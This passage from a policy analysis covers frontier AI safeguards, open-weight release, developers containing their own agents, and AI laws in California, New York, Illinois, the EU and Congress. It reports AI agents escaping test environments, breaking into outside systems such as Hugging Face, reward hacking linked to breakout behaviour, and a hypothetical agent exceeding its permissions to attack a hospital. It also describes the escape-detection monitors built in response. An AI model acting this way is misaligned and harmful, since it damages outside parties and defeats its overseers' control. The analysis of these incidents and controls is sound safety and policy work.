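The restrictions hinder legitimate users whom the company hasn't approved. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. It said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it was working to reduce the errors. But that average includes the many customers who never ask about viruses or malware. If biology and security work made up 5% of sessions and accounted for all the interventions, then at an overall rate of 4%, 80% of those sessions would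 be interrupted.

A user whose request is flagged may also get a worse answer without realising it. TechSpot reports that Fable 5 silently passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model's answer is more useful than a refusal, but a researcher who doesn't know about the switch might wrongly conclude that the newer model can't do the task.

Large companies can get approval more easily than independent researchers or small hospitals, and restricting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations excluded UK AISI and defenders outside the US. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities raised the same problem. A developer can reduce the problem by approving applicants quickly and accepting small organisations, though each new customer adds an account that someone could steal.

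Tiered access also depends on protecting the weights. Since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, someone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos's abilities. A user who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards might get much of the same benefit without stealing the weights.

### What survives an open-weight release

Few of these layers still work once a developer publishes a model's weights. Users who run the model on their own machines need no account, can leave out the classifiers and can cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it.

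Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones on average, but the two groups overlap a lot. The UK AI Security Institute broke some poorly defended closed systems about as quickly as open-weight ones. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed system can still improve its defences after release.

Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that can survive users' attempts to get around it, because they can't bring out knowledge the model never learned. The institute reports early evidence that filtering can prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is still unclear how precise and effective it is.

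Filtering has limits. A user could train the model on the missing material or connect it to a search tool. Much of the knowledge that helps someone misuse a virus also helps people make vaccines, so removing it may make the model less useful to medical researchers. Filtering is probably even harder for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same programming knowledge as finding one to repair.

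Supporters of open weights argue that the benefits often justify these risks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues list innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of power over how models behave as benefits. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep its data private, and it can keep using the model if the developer raises its prices or closes.

Open weights also help safety research. When the institute studied whether larger models are more persuasive, it gave open-weight models of different sizes the same post-training to isolate the effect of size. It couldn't do this with closed models, because their developers keep the post-training secret.

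For a model with no serious dangerous capabilities, these benefits come with little risk to public safety. The case for release is much weaker for a model that might greatly help someone make a biological weapon, because the developer can't reverse a mistaken release. Before deciding, a developer should retrain the model as an attacker might and test what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

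### Keeping a developer's own agents in

RAND's security levels focus on keeping intruders out. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered other organisations' systems in 2026, both companies also had to do more to contain their own models. Blocking outgoing traffic helps against both thieves and escaping agents, which may exploit some of the same weaknesses, such as an unnecessary internet connection or an account with too many permissions.

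Anthropic said that in the incidents it reported in July, someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment, so its agents did not have to break out. Anthropic had relied mainly on the environment being set up correctly. It has since added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

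The company also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. By default, a test should have no internet access beyond the connection to the model. Before the test begins, the testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision to find weaknesses first. They should also check that the task is possible, because an agent that can't reach its assigned target may look for another one.

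Another rule is that testers should tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The models in the July incidents had been told they had no access, which may be partly why they kept believing everything was simulated after they reached real websites. An instruction not to go online still applies if the isolation fails.

Anthropic was slow to find the problem. According to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the first incident happened in April and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Until then, Anthropic had usually checked only a sample of these records, and only after the tests had finished.

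OpenAI had a similar gap. Before July, it monitored the work it considered riskiest but not every training run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and it has redesigned its research network so that breaking through one barrier should not be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the September incident is better evidence because OpenAI already knew what had happened in the attack when it ran the test. In September, a model in training got online, and the system flagged it within 15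 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later.

Anthropic suspects that models try to escape containment partly because of reward hacking, or earning points by a shortcut, during training. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training tasks where models had taken such shortcuts or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

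The experiment supports the idea that flawed training tasks can make a model more dangerous. It doesn't show that such tasks caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says they are not the only cause of such behaviour. The company had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, and it reused those only after fixing them.

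Tests before release may not reveal this kind of behaviour. Anthropic says that its tests did not show how serious the problem was, and it has since added one with a faulty setup and no permitted solution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case with a model built for long tasks. Limited use by staff revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI withdrew the model and restored limited access only after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

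OpenAI now also has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its research systems to find ways to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Each new model may find a route that earlier ones missed, so OpenAI will have to repeat these attacks as its models improve.

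## From voluntary promises to legal duties

OpenAI can stop attacking its own research network at any time, just as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A legal duty is harder to drop because someone outside the company can enforce it. Four laws passed by December 2026 place such duties on frontier developers: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law has applied since January 2026. The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine developers for violations until August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

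The AI Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk only briefly. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

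### Publishing a framework and following it

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. Companies had promised much of this at Seoul, but a company that ignored its framework then risked little more than damage to its reputation. In California, a company now risks a penalty if it fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

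The company still writes the rules it has to follow. It must review them every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company could therefore delete a promise to pause as long as it explained why. It can also keep its legal document separate from its more ambitious policies. OpenAI does this, so breaking a promise in its Preparedness Framework may not break the law.

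New York and Illinois have also built their laws around safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute. In the EU, a company that has signed the Code gives its full framework to the Commission's AI Office, and publishes a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Officials may learn more than a company would publish, but outside researchers, who have found many of the weaknesses in company frameworks, see less.

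### Assessing and reporting risk

When a developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why.

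Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This duty covers models the public has never used, such as the one that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. But a quarterly summary could easily arrive after the decisions it describes. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model.

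EU law starts earlier, requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold for systemic risk. Under the Code, the developer then gives the AI Office a report, normally before release, with the model's test results, its safeguards and the developer's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The developer has to update the report if those reasons are no longer valid.

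### Reporting incidents

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, the developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

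The EU's Code sets different deadlines for different harms, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

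These deadlines apply to the first report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Suppose a large Californian developer uses an agent for routine maintenance of its own computers. The agent runs on a model that the company sells in the United States and the EU. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, staff discover that the agent has exceeded its permissions, broken into the network of an Irish hospital and locked the medication records. A patient has received the wrong dose and is badly hurt. The staff stop the agent, but they don't know whether it has left harmful software in other hospitals.

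| Deadline | Who must receive a report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the police | California: other patients may be in imminent danger |
| 3 March | EU AI Office | EU Code: disruption of critical infrastructure, if it is serious and irreversible |
| 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's new office | RAISE Act: 72 hours |
| 6 March | EU AI Office | EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach |
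| 16 March | Cal OES | SB 53: 15 days |
| 16 March | EU AI Office | EU Code: serious harm to health |

One early report to the AI Office could satisfy all three European deadlines. Illinois also requires incident reports. But no federal law would require the company to notify the federal government, and none of these AI laws would require it to warn other hospitals. The public might hear nothing for ten months, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and publishes only a yearly summary without company names. This incident would first appear in the summary due in January 2028.

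If the agent had broken into the hospital and left without hurting anyone, the company would probably have nothing to report in California, unless the state's rule on models that deceive their developers applied. The EU's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches could still apply. The definition in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a summary of the federal bill as introduced in July, includes loss of control even when nobody is hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that an earlier federal draft also dropped the requirement of actual harm. A regulator using this broader definition would hear about more near misses but would also have more minor reports to sort through.

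All these deadlines depend on the company noticing the incident. Anthropic didn't notice its agents' first break-in, in April 2026, until about three months later, so a 15-day deadline counted from discovery would have started only then.

### Audits

SB 53 requires companies to disclose their use of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The EU's Code already calls for developers to have independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

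An audit can check whether a company follows its framework, or whether the framework is any good. A company that promises only to test its models once a year could pass the first kind of audit by doing so. The FRONTIER Act deals with both questions. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, an auditor would certify that each large developer complies with its own framework. For very large developers, a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" would also judge whether the framework, if followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk.

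Policy Gradients supports this use of private specialists because they have more expertise and capacity than the government, and competition gives them a reason to improve. But if developers choose who checks them, competition could reward the most lenient auditor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent private market exists yet. It wants the government to do the checking first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

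That seems right for the next year or two, if the government hires enough testers. A system designed for thousands of companies, like financial auditing, would take time to build and would at first have very few companies to audit.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about problems that reports and audits miss because a company hides them or decides they are not serious enough to report. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

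These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an unrelated product who found a copy of the weights on an unprotected server would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU's general whistleblower rules protect both employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act, but they are less help to someone who sees a danger that doesn't break any rule.

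### Approval before release

None of the four laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can demand information, test a model itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers work reasonably well for models that customers reach through an API, but an order issued after an open-weight model is released comes too late to recover the copies already downloaded.

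Some American proposals would require review or approval before a model is released. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new model, which the agency would examine for its usefulness in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the review.

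That default protects companies from indefinite delay, but it would also let models through unexamined if the agency were overworked. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same point about another proposed pre-release test, which it says would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

### Penalties and enforcement

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty |
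|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

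For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million. An American company with $20 billion in revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, about every 26 minutes. A single penalty would hardly affect it, but a company could commit several violations, and the publicity of a lawsuit might cost it more than the fine. Penalties that grow each day give a company a stronger reason to fix a continuing problem quickly.

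Regulators have little experience of enforcement so far. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only a few months. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, shows that the state is willing to sue a frontier developer over loss of control, but it offers little evidence of how effective such laws are until there is a judgment.

### Why the states began with disclosure

Lawmakers face what the California Report called an evidence dilemma. If they wait for proof of harm, the proof may come from a disaster. But if they act now, they may require precautions that turn out to be useless and hard to repeal. Disclosure laws are meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

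The report called its approach "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe how it works in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study of SB 53 published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical knowledge, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The American Enterprise Institute, which is usually sceptical of regulation, also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

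The Carnegie study found that in the year after SB 53 passed, risks that had been hypothetical became serious and documented. Models discovered and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious. It supports SB 53 as a first step but argues that California still needs to build up its evaluation capacity, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

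The first two of these are the "verify" half of the approach. SB 53 has made companies publish more, but it does not require audits, and its reporting rules may not have covered the Hugging Face attack, the best-known incident of the year. Much of what the public knows about the attack came from Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's voluntary report and METR's investigation. If the law is supposed to produce the evidence for later laws, it should have required a report on the attack.

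People move between the companies, the regulators and the researchers who study them. One of the Carnegie study's writers now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. California needs their expertise, but these moves give outsiders a reason to want the verification done by someone with no stake in the result.

### The case for binding standards

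In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, arguing that transparency will keep falling short unless the government also sets binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted the government to enforce those standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further.

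After the incidents of 2026, a government might set a binding standard that requires every developer to monitor cyber tests live and to cut off internet access by default. Under SB 53, by contrast, each company decides whether to include such a rule in its framework. A careful company will probably do so anyway, but a binding standard would also cover companies that wouldn't, and it would protect the careful one from losing business because it spent more on safety.

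A standard can be wrong, though, and a company may then work to pass an outdated test. Governments can reduce this problem by specifying the result they want and letting companies choose the method. But governments still need a way to measure the result, and there is no reliable measure yet for loss of control.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports something close to licensing for the most advanced models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November he proposed requiring companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. He also proposed independent tests, after which the government could block an unsafe model, and suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and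 that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing large AI companies as well as their riskiest systems. Under her proposal, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. Its executives would have to certify its safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. The proposal is an outline and doesn't define "AI company". It also includes union representation on boards and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, so its supporters would have to win support for measures that have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

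### The case that disclosure already costs too much

Critics on the other side consider even the existing duties a burden. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has tried to remove regulation that it believes could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework, but states have continued to pass laws.

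The direct cost of disclosure falls mostly on large frontier developers, because smaller ones have fewer duties, and it is probably small relative to their revenue. A developer that employed 20 people on this work at $400,000 each would spend $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold and 0.04% for one with $20 billion.

Overlapping rules are a better reason to object. In the hospital example, the company would have to work out which of several definitions applied and send reports to different offices while its engineers were still looking for other victims. Each new state law could add another deadline. SB 53 allows for one solution by letting Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, but Congress hasn't passed such a rule.

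Disclosure can also make companies promise less, because once a published framework becomes enforceable, their lawyers have good reason to replace "we will pause" with "we will consider appropriate measures". A minimum standard for what frameworks must contain would limit this. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to write such a standard within 180 days.

### Australia, Britain and the White House accord

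Other governments are moving towards binding rules. On 10 November 2026, Australia, where an agent had reached the Medicare portal in June, announced a plan for mandatory rules and a regulator. Britain was still at the proposal stage in October, and UK AISI still needs developers' consent to test their models.

The US federal government relies on a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent board members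 should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, and it doesn't specify what auditors must test or who they should be. A company could therefore satisfy it with a shallow audit by a firm it chose. But the accord commits Nvidia and xAI to the same basic arrangement as Anthropic and OpenAI, and it allows for the possibility that the government will eventually turn the measures into law.

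On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- by 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces how it will put its controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls;
- also by 31 January, it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

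Outsiders will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor saw anything important. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

### Review before release in the United States

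Trump also signed an executive order on 2 June that directed agencies to set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. Developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly rules out using this arrangement as a licence or permit.

Developers may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" test after seeing how the administration treated Anthropic. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration imposed export controls on the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted them around the end of June after a standoff with the company. The White House also intervened in September to delay UK AISI's access to new models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval for each release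 would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

Informal pressure can work quickly, but it gives the public no published standard and the company no clear way to appeal. A later administration could also stop applying it, or use it against a company for political reasons.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December, three serious frontier AI bills were under discussion. Representative Lori Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his announcement on Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government some power to block dangerous models.

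| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Models need approval | Yes |
| When the government can block a model | When it presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Before release, by withholding approval | Before release if it seems unacceptably dangerous, and by emergency order |
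| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Republican sponsor | None for the revised version | None | Celeste Maloy |

Under FRONTIER, a company can release a model unless officials find a reason to intervene, whereas under MONITOR it must keep the model internal until officials approve the release. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was for GPT-6 Astra on 7 August. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold, but that might not have been enough to prove an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensing authority could have refused approval until it knew more.

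Of the three, only SAFE would have the government itself test models, both before a company uses them internally and before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, such as a break-in during a test. CAISI could limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which would let it forbid fully automated AI research. Companies would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

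Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would grow about 20-fold in that time. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so the government could still respond to an obvious danger. But during those 18 months it would lack most of the tests that might reveal less obvious dangers.

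The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. But the bill excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming or other structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began during such testing.

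The sponsors have moved away from blocking state laws. As introduced in July, FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision of 19 November would override only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build new models. The change may have lost her the support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original bill with her and has not signed on to the new version.

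Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, which means winning over about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several subjects on which the parties might agree, including compulsory safety frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Until Congress acts, the binding rules for American developers will come from the states and the EU.
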